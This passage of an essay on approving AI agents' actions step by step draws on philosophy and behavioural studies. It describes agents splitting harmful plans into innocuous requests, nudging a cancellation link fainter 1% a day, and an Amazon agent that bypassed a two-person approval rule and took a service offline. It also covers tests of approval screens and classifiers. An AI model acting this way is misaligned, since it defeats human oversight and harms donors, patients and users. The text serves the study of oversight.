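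Kagan applies the same reasoning to buying a chicken. One purchase almost never changes how many birds a farm raises. But there must be some number T such that every T-th purchase leads to an order for another T chickens. A shopper who doesn't know which purchases trigger an order has a 1 in T chance of causing T chickens to suffer, which averages out to one chicken per purchase. This average is the same for any T, because a larger T makes the order bigger in the same proportion as it makes triggering one less likely.

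Mark Budolfson objects that people often know enough to rule out that their purchase will trigger a change in production. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest to a neighbour as fuel for nearly what they cost him. He would print more only if sales passed 18,000. One more sale has almost no chance of making him print more, so its expected effect is far below the average effect per sale. Hedden accepts the example but thinks it depends on knowing both where the trigger is and how many other people will buy. A shopper who knows only that a supply chain has some slack knows little about either. Slack also absorbs short-term changes better than long-term ones, since lower profits this year can lead a farmer to leave the business next year.

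The Single Torturer falls between these examples. He knows he is making the 501st turn, just as Richard's customer knows roughly what the month's sales will be. Unlike that customer, he doesn't know which turns make the pain worse, so he can't assume that his own turn is harmless.

Hedden identifies two limits to the expected-value argument. The first is that if infinitely many people each have a switch, and disaster follows only if infinitely many use it, no one person's switch can make the difference. Real plans don't have that problem, but they may well have the second, which arises when two things are *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Two very different careers might be on a par, since a small pay rise in one needn't make it the better choice. If neighbouring states are on a par, a series can go from good to terrible without any state being worse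 than the one before, so there may be no trigger. Hedden argues that an attractive theory of how to choose between options on a par would still forbid the steps.

Suppose 200 charities each use an agent that asks to send the same widow one polite letter a year. Each charity has its own reviewer, who sees only one harmless letter. A reviewer who approves it because one letter wouldn't upset the widow is using the Harmless Torturers' excuse, that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. A reviewer could instead count a share of the total distress against each letter, but only if they knew the combined effect of all 200. Their own charity's log wouldn't show that, because the other 199 letters belong to other charities' plans.

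### A series of improvements

A reviewer who knows the end point may still not know when to refuse. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994) describes a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting, for which he gets $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. At 1,000 he would have $10 million and would gladly return it all to go back to 0.

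He therefore prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences are informed, since he may spend part of each week trying out the settings and comparing them.

Similarly, an agent that runs a charity's website could ask every day to make the link for cancelling a monthly gift 1% fainter. Nobody would see the difference from the day before, but a few more people would keep giving. After 300 changes, the link would have 5% of its original contrast, and donors who wanted to stop wouldn't be able to find it.

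If pain and money had fixed values that added up, some of the man's steps would have to be mistakes. For example, if all the money is worth +1,000 and all the pain −1,500, the average step loses half a point. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest that he could discover this by describing each setting many times. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. That would be evidence of a real difference in pain, and at some point the extra pain would no longer be worth $10,000.

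Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply with the example of a smoker. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. Every choice to smoke is then like the last, so the standard theory of rational choice permits a person with stable preferences only to smoke always or never. Yet it seems sensible to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit, even though there is no particular cigarette at which the trade stops being worthwhile. The hundred-step plan has the same structure, because the reviewer accepts the 0.9% risk at each step but not the 59.5% risk of the whole plan.

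They also think it reasonable to accept any one of the self-torturer's offers on its own. Suppose Barry has back pain as bad as a middling setting on the device, and researchers offer him $100,000 to take one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. He would be foolish to refuse, however bad the pain is already. The self-torturer's case is different because he knows more offers are coming. If he forgot every earlier stage and expected no later one, each choice would look sensible, though he would end up in agony. A reviewer with no log of an AI's earlier steps and no forecast of its later ones is in the same position.

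### Why stop anywhere?

Quinn and Bratman recommend that the man decide at the start to stop at, say, 300, and then keep to that plan. Bratman argues that if the man breaks his resolution once, he can expect to keep going to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt this. Someone who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind and stops at 26 has more money and feels no worse, so it is hard to see what she did wrong.

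White (2015) raises a more basic objection in *The Problem of Self-Torture*. A man who never makes a plan, trusts himself to stop in time and ends up at setting 1,000 has broken no resolution, yet he has clearly gone wrong. His main mistake isn't the failure to plan, because another man who also made no plan could avoid that mistake by stopping at a sensible setting.

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if none of the choices in it is. They treat a life reasonably free of pain as a *vague project*, like writing a good book. A writer has to spend many hours at the desk, but no particular hour is necessary, and reading one more newspaper article never ruins the book. Yet someone who always reads one more article will fail to write it. Having such a project means that the writer must work often enough and may, at many particular moments, work even when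 another article would be more enjoyable. Similarly, the self-torturer must stop somewhere and may stop at any of many settings.

White keeps the idea of a plan but doesn't require the man to have made one. His choices are judged against the plans it *would have been* reasonable to adopt at the start, and going to 1,000 isn't among them. He can therefore be faulted for going to 1,000 even if he never planned, but not if he stopped in time. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, likewise allows that going one setting further might always serve the man's preferences best, but denies that he always ought to do it.

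Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, suspects that the self-torturer puzzle is a version of the ancient sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves none. Everyone agrees that something is wrong with that argument, so it gives nobody a reason to revise the theory of rational choice. If Elson is right, one of the self-torturer's steps may be a mistake, even though nobody can say which.

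The dispute affects whether stepwise approval is sound. In the charity's plan and the two-drug case, a reviewer who knew the context could find a step to refuse. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, some series of steps are unacceptable as a whole even though every step would pass a reviewer with a perfect record of the past and a perfect forecast. They are writing about rationality, and the self-torturer harms only himself. But the same pattern can arise when an agent's steps affect other people, because leaving donors free to cancel is as vague an aim as avoiding pain.

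Backward induction can't help the reviewer, because it needs a best plan to work back from and there isn't one. Stopping at any setting below 1,000 is worse than stopping one setting later, and stopping at 1,000 is worse than never starting. Looking for the last *acceptable* stopping point works only if there is one. Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast the self-torturer with someone who wants to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven shops. Having walked past six, that person must go into the seventh. Fading the link one barely visible change at a time has no step like the seventh shop, where the choice can't be put off any longer.

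The reviewer therefore needs a stopping rule, which must be partly arbitrary. The charity could decide in advance that the link must keep at least 80% of its original contrast, which allows 22 of the agent's changes. The 23rd change is no worse than the 22nd, and the agent can truthfully report that no donor would notice it. On White's view, the reviewer may still refuse it, even if the charity never wrote the rule down, as long as a reasonable plan would have stopped at about that point.

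## Steps that are wrong alone and acceptable together

Requiring separate approval for each step can block a good plan. In the care plan, only the cancellation looked wrong, and the enrolment excused it. Huemer gives a harder case, in which every step looks wrong even to someone who knows about the other steps.

### Torture Transfer

Mary works in a prison where guards are unjustly torturing two prisoners with electric current. Call them Abe and Bob. Mary can't stop the torture, but she can reach two dials. Turning up Abe's dial adds 1 unit to Abe's pain and takes 2 units off Bob's. Turning up Bob's dial does the reverse. Mary turns Abe's dial and, immediately afterwards, Bob's. Counting less pain as a gain, the effects are:

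| | Effect on Abe | Effect on Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Turn Abe's dial | −1 | +2 |
| Turn Bob's dial | +2 | −1 |
| Turn both | +1 | +1 |

If both men start at 3 units of pain, their levels are 4 and 1 after Abe's dial is turned, and 2 each once Bob's is turned as well.

Huemer uses the case against *Weak Deontology*, the view that some ways of harming a person are wrong even if they bring someone else a comparable but greater benefit. Almost everyone except consequentialists accepts this. Most people think, for example, that a doctor may not kill one healthy patient to give his organs to five others. Hurting Abe more to relieve Bob looks like a harm of the same kind. After Mary has done it, hurting Bob more to relieve Abe looks wrong for the same reason.

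1. If A is wrong, and B is wrong given A, then doing both is wrong.
2. If Weak Deontology is true, turning Abe's dial is wrong.
3. If Weak Deontology is true, turning Bob's dial is wrong given that Mary has turned Abe's.
4. So if Weak Deontology is true, turning both dials is wrong (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Turning both dials isn't wrong.
6. So Weak Deontology is false (from 4 and 5).

Line 1 is the 2009 version of Two Wrongs. Without the words "given A", it would face an obvious counterexample. To defuse a bomb, Sam has to cut a red wire and a blue wire at the same moment. Cutting only one sets it off, so it would be wrong to cut the blue wire alone. But given that Sam is cutting the red wire, he should cut the blue one too, so the principle doesn't forbid cutting both. The care plan has the same structure, but Mary's dials don't, because each dial has the same effect whether or not she turns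 the other.

Line 5 is hard to deny. If a single dial took 1 unit off each man's pain, Mary should obviously turn it, and Individuation Independence implies that it doesn't matter if she needs two movements to do the same thing. Huemer models this principle on Galileo's objection to Aristotle, who thought that heavier things fall faster. On Aristotle's view, a musket ball and a cannonball tied together should fall faster than the cannonball alone if they count as one object, but slower if they count as two, because the musket ball would hold the cannonball back. But how people count objects can't affect how fast they fall.

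*The biggest problem with deontology* quotes a more everyday version from one of Huemer's books. Someone wants to give money to two people but can't pay it in directly. He can, however, run a program that steals $1 from the first person's account and puts $2 in the second's, with the extra dollar coming from him. A second program does the reverse. Each program steals, but running both gives each person a dollar. An agent with access to a payment system could easily send a reviewer two such requests, and a plan checker that forbids every bad action, like the one Krarup and colleagues use, would reject both.

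### Ways out for the deontologist

Abe wouldn't agree to Mary turning only his dial, but he might agree on condition that she then turns Bob's, and Bob might agree on the matching condition. If both agree, both turns are permissible and there is no paradox. Huemer replies that the prisoners might not agree to this. Each could be so indignant about the torture that he consents only to the option that is best for him, in which Mary turns just the other man's dial. Someone can prefer being punched by a mugger to being shot without consenting to the punch. Mary is then not permitted to turn either dial, although both men would rather she turned both than neither.

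The economist Bryan Caplan has questioned whether that result is so strange, since people have no right to vaccinate a man who refuses, even if he admits that the benefit far exceeds the pain of the needle. Huemer, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club*, answers that nobody needs permission to stop torturing someone, or to turn the torture down. On common deontological views, Mary does need permission to turn one person's torture up for another's sake, so the puzzle remains. Huemer's answer seems right about torture but less convincing about bank accounts, whose owners aren't already being wronged. An agent can also usually ask the owners, and when it can, getting both people's consent to the pair of steps is a better solution than any of the philosophical ones.

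A thief who has taken $100 from one person may not take $50 from another to repay the first. Likewise, even if turning Bob's dial compensates Abe for the harm Mary has just done him, that doesn't justify turning it. Huemer also borrows a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson in which a doctor poisons five patients and repents, but may not kill a healthy sixth even though only the sixth's organs can save them.

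Unlike these victims, Bob has less pain overall, but Huemer thinks Mary may still harm him. Suppose a faulty machine is gradually reducing the current to its victim, and a sadist called Jane turns it up a little. The victim's pain still falls, but by less than it would have, and Jane plainly harms him.

Another reply, which Huemer considers more promising at first sight, is that an act isn't a forbidden harm if it belongs to a set of acts that benefits everyone concerned. This would let someone save a man's life and then beat him up, so Huemer suggests adding that every act in the set must be essential to the overall benefit. He still thinks the condition is ad hoc, and he has two further cases against it.

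- Mary finds Abe at 4 and Bob at 1, and can turn only Bob's dial. She can't remember whether she or another guard turned Abe's. It seems absurd that she should have to find out before deciding, since the prisoners are in the same position either way.
- Mary turns Abe's dial and quits her job. Ten years later she comes across the same two men in another prison and turns Bob's. Both acts seem wrong. If the earlier act is irrelevant after ten years, Huemer argues, it is also irrelevant after one second.

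Neither case seems decisive. People often have to check the past to know what they may do now, for instance whether a customer has already paid. In the ten-year case, Mary decides twice, each time to hurt one man for the other's sake, and a deontologist could say that only a single decision to do both is permissible. Huemer can reply that, as he stipulates, Mary would turn either dial even without the other. The deontologist then has to say that turning both is permissible only for someone who means to do both, and Thomson and Scanlon deny that intentions matter in this way.

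Portmore's maximalism does better than simply calling the two turns one act. Turning both dials is a permissible course of action, so each turn is permissible as part of it, whether the turns count as one act or two. Line 2 is therefore false. If the same movements would be wrong when counted as two acts, calling them one act makes the verdict depend on the counting, which Individuation Independence rules out.

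A deontologist could also add a general rule in favour of any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Kacper Kowalczyk has shown that such a rule can leave no permissible option. In a case that *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* retells, a trolley will kill two of three people, Al, Bea and Cal, unless someone pushes the third off a footbridge into its path. The three rotate, with Al on the bridge first, then Bea, then Cal, then Al again. An onlooker can push whoever is on the bridge, or leave, which stops the rotation and lets the other two die. Leaving at the start also mildly traumatises Al.

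Leaving is always better than pushing at the same stage, because pushing kills someone. But pushing at one stage is always better than leaving at the next. For example, if the onlooker pushes Al, only Al dies, while if the onlooker leaves once Bea is on the bridge, both Al and Cal die. So leaving at the start is better than every later option, including the last, which is to wait until Al is back on the bridge and do nothing. Yet waiting leads to the same deaths as leaving at the start, without the trauma, so it is better than leaving at the start, and every option is therefore worse than some other option.

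### What consequentialism costs

Huemer concludes that consequentialism is the only natural solution. On that view, each turn is right by itself because it lowers the total pain by 1 unit. But the view also implies that the doctor may kill the healthy patient for his organs, and Huemer admits he has nothing to say that makes this much easier to accept.

*Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?* describes Huemer as a deontologist without a good solution to the puzzle, and presents a version in which two people each want to relieve a different victim of 2 units of pain by adding 1 unit to the other victim's. Neither can act unless a third person presses a button that enables both. Pressing it would leave both victims better off, but its only effect would be to enable two acts that deontologists consider seriously wrong, and it is surely wrong to do something that has only that effect.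 A reviewer who approves the actions of two AI agents may be in the same position as the person with the button.

A reader's comment under the post argues that consequentialists have the same difficulty. If one group boycotts a restaurant for using eggs from caged hens, the restaurant has less money for smaller welfare reforms and the hens do worse. If two groups boycott it, the restaurant switches to cage-free eggs. Enabling both boycotts is therefore good, although each is bad by itself. The example counts against the principle about enabling wrongs, but not against Two Wrongs, because once one group is boycotting the restaurant, the other does good by joining. Even a consequentialist reviewer would block both boycotts if they judged each alone, so adopting consequentialism isn't enough to make stepwise approval complete.

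### Losing twice and winning together

Similar reversals can occur when an agent harms nobody and only has to decide whom to help. According to *limited aggregation*, also called partial aggregation, many weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one, but only if each is strong enough to be relevant to it. For example, enough people facing paraplegia can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people facing the loss of a finger can.

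Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, works with four levels of harm: death, paraplegia, loss of a limb and loss of a finger. A person's claim to be spared one of these harms can be weighed against claims up to two levels above it. Two claims balance one on the next level up, so four balance one two levels up. Suppose a hospital's AI agent has to choose which wards get scarce resources.

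| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of wards | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | 2 |
| Second pair of wards | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | 2 |
| Both pairs together | 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | 1 |

Four limbs balance a life, so five outweigh it. Similarly, 1,000 fingers outweigh the 100 cases of paraplegia, since 400 would balance them. In the combined choice, Hart compares the limbs with the paraplegia, which is closer to them in seriousness than death is. The paraplegia outweighs the limbs, leaving only fingers to set against the death, and fingers are irrelevant to it. A reviewer who saw two separate requests for option 1 would refuse both but approve them as a package.

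Joe Horton argued in 2018 that every limited view has either this result or a worse one. If we compare the five limbs with the death instead, the limbs outweigh it. The fingers then become relevant again and outweigh the paraplegia, so option 2 wins. This removes the reversal in the table but creates another. In a choice between one life and 1,000 fingers, the life wins. If we add 100 cases of paraplegia to the life's side and only five limbs to the other, the life's side loses, although it has gained more claims and stronger ones.

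Hart agrees that this second result would be devastating, but avoids it by always comparing claims with the closest relevant ones. Under this rule, the people who lose also get a better explanation, because it is easier to accept coming second to others with similar needs. The reversal in the table is unavoidable. If the agent had compared the death with the fingers, and the paraplegia with the limbs, option 1's patients would have won both times. Hart thinks limited aggregationists can accept the reversal, because how much a claim counts depends on which claims it competes with.

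Horton objects that the verdict would then depend on trivial things, such as arm length. If each pair of wards has its own pair of buttons, someone with short arms has to press one button and then the other, and should save the limbs and then the fingers. Someone with longer arms could press both at once, and may save the life and the people facing paraplegia. Hart replies that arm length is irrelevant because the choices count as one only if they interact. For instance, the buttons might share a wire, so that choosing the limbs rules out treating the paraplegia and choosing the fingers rules out saving the life.

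That reply also has an awkward consequence. With separate wires there are four possible outcomes, and Hart's view supports saving the limbs and the fingers. The shared wire removes only the two mixed outcomes, which nobody was going to choose, yet Hart's view then supports the opposite outcome. It is hard to see why losing two unwanted options should reverse the choice between the other two.

### Six islands

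Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue that no view of this kind can be adequate. Curing one headache seems worth a one-in-a-zillion chance that someone else dies. But doing that a zillion times amounts to trading a life for a zillion headaches. This resembles the problem about risk thresholds. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the argument works without any risk. Suppose that saving 20 arms outweighs saving a life and saving 20 fingers outweighs saving an arm, but saving any number of fingers never outweighs saving a life. On each of three days, someone has to choose which of two islands to rescue.

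| | One island | The other island | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | 1 life |

Choosing the better option every day saves 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, while choosing the worse option every day saves twice as many of each. If each day's choice came as a separate request, the reviewer would refuse all three steps of the plan that saves more.

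To turn this into a refutation of limited aggregation, one needs three assumptions about choices over time.

- A choice in a series gets the same verdict as the same choice made once, if the choices don't affect one another.
- If each choice in a series is permissible, so is the series.
- If a series is permissible, it is also permissible to pick its outcome in a single choice.

Wu thinks the fault lies in this combination, because it also conflicts with judgements that have nothing to do with aggregation. If coffee and tea are on a par for someone, they may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, and coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday. Yet in a single choice they would be foolish to take the two drinks without the two dollars. Another of Wu's examples is about sacrifice. Perhaps people should always accept one more second of great pain to spare a hundred others an hour of it,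 though nobody has to accept decades. (Wu equates 20,000 such seconds with five and a half decades. They come to about five and a half hours, so the example needs more than a billion choices.)

According to Wu, the assumptions mix two ways of choosing. On the *Immediate Perspective*, people consider only what the present choice affects. Nothing they do on Monday affects Wednesday's islands, so they should save the 40 arms. On the *Planning Perspective*, they pick the best series available and save the two lives. Horton objects to each.

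The Immediate Perspective seems absurd if the rescuer can also settle everything on Monday, because it would then favour saving the larger total at once but forbid the three daily choices that lead to the same result. The Planning Perspective seems absurd if the rescuer has a weak heart and may die after the first choice, because what to do on Monday then depends on the rescuer's health. Wu answers that each objection persuades only someone who already accepts the other perspective, so believers in limited aggregation should pick one and not worry about the objection to it. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't tell a reviewer whether to use the Immediate Perspective, which fits approving a plan step by step, or the Planning Perspective, which fits approving it as a whole.

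Wu suggests that the answer may depend on whether the choices affect the same people. In the islands example, they affect each person only once, and the separateness of persons may forbid mixing reasons from different days. In the coffee example, they affect the same person twice, so planning seems appropriate. Mary's dials also affect the same two men twice. If Wu's suggestion is right, a deontologist can judge Mary's two turns together without having to do the same for every series of choices about different people.

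### Approving a package

In *package approval*, a reviewer accepts or rejects a group of steps together, and the approval covers each step only as part of the group. Suppose Ann has a hospital appointment near Ben's home, and Ben has one near Ann's. An agent could swap the appointments and save both people a long journey. A reviewer who saw only the request to take away Ann's appointment should refuse it.

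Someone can approve the swap without approving each half on its own. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014), a paper on the logic of obligation, gives a medical example. A surgical team may be obliged to give an anaesthetic and make an incision, but it doesn't follow that the team must make the incision even if it hasn't given the anaesthetic. Portmore's closure principle implies that the team may make the incision, but only because it can do so as part of the complete operation.

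So if the agent takes Ann's appointment and then can't move Ben's, the permission lapses, because Ann agreed to a swap and has only lost her appointment. The agent should give it back if possible, and as with Professor Procrastinate, it may be better not to start if the second half is unlikely to happen. Undoing the first half is less simple for Mary, because if Bob's dial jams after she has turned Abe's, turning Abe's back adds 2 units to Bob's pain. A deontologist may think she should do it anyway, since Bob's relief came at Abe's expense. A consequentialist would leave the dial where it is, because total pain is lower than when she started. The reviewer therefore needs to settle in advance what the agent should do if it can't finish.

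New information can also undermine a package of steps. In another of Kowalczyk's cases, the three people near the trolley are in suitcases, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the footbridge would lower each person's risk of death from two thirds to one third, so all three would want it. But the push takes an hour, and after half an hour the pusher will see who is inside. That person then has strong reason to object, although stopping will leave them worse off than if the pusher had never started. An agent reorganising a clinic's appointments could face a milder version of this problem if every patient can expect to gain at the start, but the agent discovers halfway through which ones will lose.

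Packages could also be used to get a wrong act approved by bundling it with something good. Huemer's condition on sets of acts is a useful test here, though he rejects it as a defence of deontology. It requires that everyone concerned gain overall and that every step be essential to the gain. The appointment swap passes. If the charity's agent offered widowed donors free grief counselling along with the Friday letter, the package would fail, because the counselling doesn't require the letter. The test is too strict for the hospital wards, where helping some patients means not helping others. There the reviewer needs a single request that lists all the patients competing for the same resources.

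## Whether reviewers shown the steps can see the whole

A request that lists everyone it affects helps only if the reviewer considers its parts together. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades whether people do this with linked choices, mostly in experiments about money. Recently, computer scientists have run similar tests on people who supervise AI agents and on the agents themselves.

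### Two choices on one page

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to read two choices and then make both.

- Either a sure gain of $240 (A) or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (B).
- Either a sure loss of $750 (C) or a 75% chance of losing $1,000 (D).

Many people like a sure gain but will gamble to escape a sure loss, and 73% chose A and D. Adding the two choices together gives these results:

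| | 25% of the time | 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 240 + 0 = +$240 | 240 − 1,000 = −$760 |
| B and C | 1,000 − 750 = +$250 | 0 − 750 = −$750 |

The chances are the same for both pairs, but choosing B and C leaves people $10 better off in each column. When Tversky and Kahneman combined each pair into a single gamble and offered people the choice, everyone chose B and C.

*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) also describes a later version by Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker, who paid people according to their choices. In that version, 28% chose A and D and 11% chose B and C. The other participants' choices don't reveal whether they considered the two decisions together. So the mistake is less common when money is at stake, but some people still make it.

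Neither A nor D is a foolish choice by itself, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would have no reason to object to either.

### Sharing money between two strangers

Economists call the habit of deciding each part of a problem separately *narrow bracketing*. Ellis and Freeman tested for it in three experiments with about 100 people each. In the experiment closest to ethics, participants divided tokens between two strangers, here called Kim and Lee. In one round, the first pot held ten tokens, each worth $1 to Kim or $1.20 to Lee, and the second held sixteen tokens, each worth $1 to either.

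| | Kim gets | Lee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Split each pot evenly | 5 + 8 = $13 | 6 + 8 = $14 |
| Give Lee the whole first pot, then split the second 14 to 2 in Kim's favour | 0 + 14 = $14 | 12 + 2 = $14 |

Splitting each pot evenly costs Kim a dollar without giving Lee any more. Yet Ellis and Freeman report in their appendix that the median choice in each pot was an even split. Only 14 of the 102 participants divided the money so that neither stranger could get more without the other getting less.

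The idea that each pot should be shared fairly seems a weak defence of the even splits. Both pots go to the same two people at the same time, and Wu thinks planning is appropriate when choices affect the same people. It's hard to see why Kim would favour a principle that costs her a dollar and helps nobody.

In another experiment, participants bought imaginary apples and oranges, and a table showed how much money each combination would earn. When there was one shop, 91% of their choices were exactly the best available. When there were two shops with different prices, no more than 27 of the 101 participants made choices consistent with planning for both shops together. So they could read the table and wanted the money, but most still treated each shop as a separate problem.

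Across the three experiments, Ellis and Freeman classify 73% of participants as narrow bracketers and 14% as people who considered the whole. Only 5% fell between the two, which suggests that most people either combine the parts or don't think of doing so.

Ellis and Freeman's participants were dividing small sums in a laboratory, and a reviewer might take more care over patients or donors. In other ways their task was easier than a reviewer's, because they had nothing to remember and only two quantities to add. They also had both parts in front of them, unlike Ought's judges, who each saw one part of an argument and so could not have put all the evidence together.

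### One more step

People also judge a step differently when it is added to a plan than when it is part of the plan from the start. Hadar, Danziger and Morwitz (2021), in *Choice bracketing and experience-based choice*, describe an example from Donald Redelmeier and Tversky. A gamble offers a 50% chance of winning $2,000 and a 50% chance of losing $500. Most people preferred playing it six times to playing it five times, but most refused a sixth play when told that they had already played five times and didn't yet know the results.

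The sixth gamble is the same in both cases. The narrow view makes people too cautious in this example but makes a reviewer too permissive with the charity's letter, so approving one step at a time doesn't reliably lead reviewers to safer decisions.

Prompting people to look further ahead can help. In an experiment by Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Rabin, people could take a gamble on each of five days. Half of those who decided about all five days at once took the first day's gamble, compared with 32% of those who decided day by day.

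Hadar and colleagues tried a gentler method in which people still made one choice at a time. In one of their four studies, 120 students chose between two coffee shops every day for 30 days and learned the prices only by buying coffee. After 20 days, some students received ten coupons, each good for one purchase. Others received a single coupon for their next ten purchases at whichever shop they picked. Across the four studies, people who had a reason to think about several choices together were more likely to pick the option that was better on average.

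But the coupon told the students which choices to group, and the choices were all alike. A reviewer with forty requests from the charity's agent would first have to work out that these three belong together.

### Misconduct that grows slowly

When a reviewer does remember earlier steps, the memory can make the next one look more normal. In four laboratory studies reported in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), people assigned to catch cheating criticised misconduct less if it had grown gradually than if it had appeared abruptly. The same tendency would help the agent that fades the charity's cancellation link by 1% a day, since each version looks acceptable next to yesterday's.

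This evidence warrants some caution because Francesca Gino co-wrote the paper, and other researchers have alleged fraud in the data of some of her other papers. She denies the allegations. The Many Co-Authors project, which records where the data in her joint papers came from, includes this paper in its review.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports four experiments by a different team, David Welsh and others, who found that people cheat more readily when they can start with small misdeeds that are easy to excuse. Those experiments concern the people who cheat, so they support the claim about watchdogs only indirectly.

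### Four ways to ask for approval

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better approval screen can make up for these habits. It distinguishes two kinds of breach. A *local violation*, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. A *cumulative violation* is visible only when the reviewer relates the request to earlier steps.

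In their main example, a user tells an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine.

Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, twenty for each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, and half of the requests broke the user's rules.

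- The *bare prompt* gave a short description of the action.
- The *detailed prompt* added specifics such as the exact file and recipient.
- The *log* added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order.
- The *ledger* contained the same facts as the log, but it linked the relevant ones and stated their combined effect. In the example, it stated that the attachment came from the full invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It left the reviewer to decide whether this broke the rules.

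| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

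Approvals of unsafe requests fell by 37 between the bare prompt and the ledger, while approvals of harmless requests fell by only 7, so people with fuller screens weren't simply refusing more of everything.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The last difference, between the log and the ledger, is uncertain. After adjustment for other factors, such as task length, the estimate is a drop of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8.

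There is also reason to doubt that the ledger worked by piecing the history together. If it had, it should have helped mainly with cumulative violations. Approvals of those fell from 29 to 22 out of 80, or about 9 points. But approvals of local violations, which reviewers can spot without the history, fell by almost as much, from 10 to 7 out of 40. Where the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for such cases and that reviewers may need a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. All of these groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

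In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitoring software behind the ledger detected 107 of 120 violations. When the software could block actions, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks, down from 104.

The user had also written down the rule, and the two fuller screens showed it to the volunteers. The charity's reviewer would have no such help, because nobody at the charity told the agent to leave bereaved people alone. Software that tracks files could probably still connect the letter to the earlier searches, since the agent used them to make the mailing list. A screen could then state that the agent picked these people because they were recently widowed and that the letter would press them for money. Most reviewers would presumably refuse it. But the software would need some basis for selecting the deaths to mention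 over other details, such as the typeface.

### How closely people look

Half of the requests in that study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Real reviewers mostly see harmless requests, so the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't show how carefully they check.

Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a practice environment. At one point in each session, a permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

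Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't protecting their own files. But real users often skip checking. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips these requests.

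The dangerous commands in this experiment were local violations, which a careful person could have spotted without knowing the earlier steps. People who miss those are unlikely to notice a breach spread over three requests. The classifier's 89% is also no evidence that it would catch the charity's letter, because the letter isn't dangerous by itself.

Smaller studies of programmers had similar findings. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises two. In interviews, seventeen developers said they spot-checked their agents and relied on rules of thumb. In the other study, four engineers paid less attention as a task went on.

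Evidence from actual accidents is harder to use. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 reported incidents and concluded that an approval checkpoint would have missed some of them. In one, an Amazon agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Reviewers can't assess steps they are never shown. Public records also seldom describe what the people involved saw on their screens, so nobody can count how often someone approved every step of a harmful plan.

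### Plans that look reasonable

Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions, which might suggest asking people to approve the plan rather than each action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of review with 248 people. An assistant running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, planned six simulated everyday tasks and then carried them out. Some people could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and some neither.

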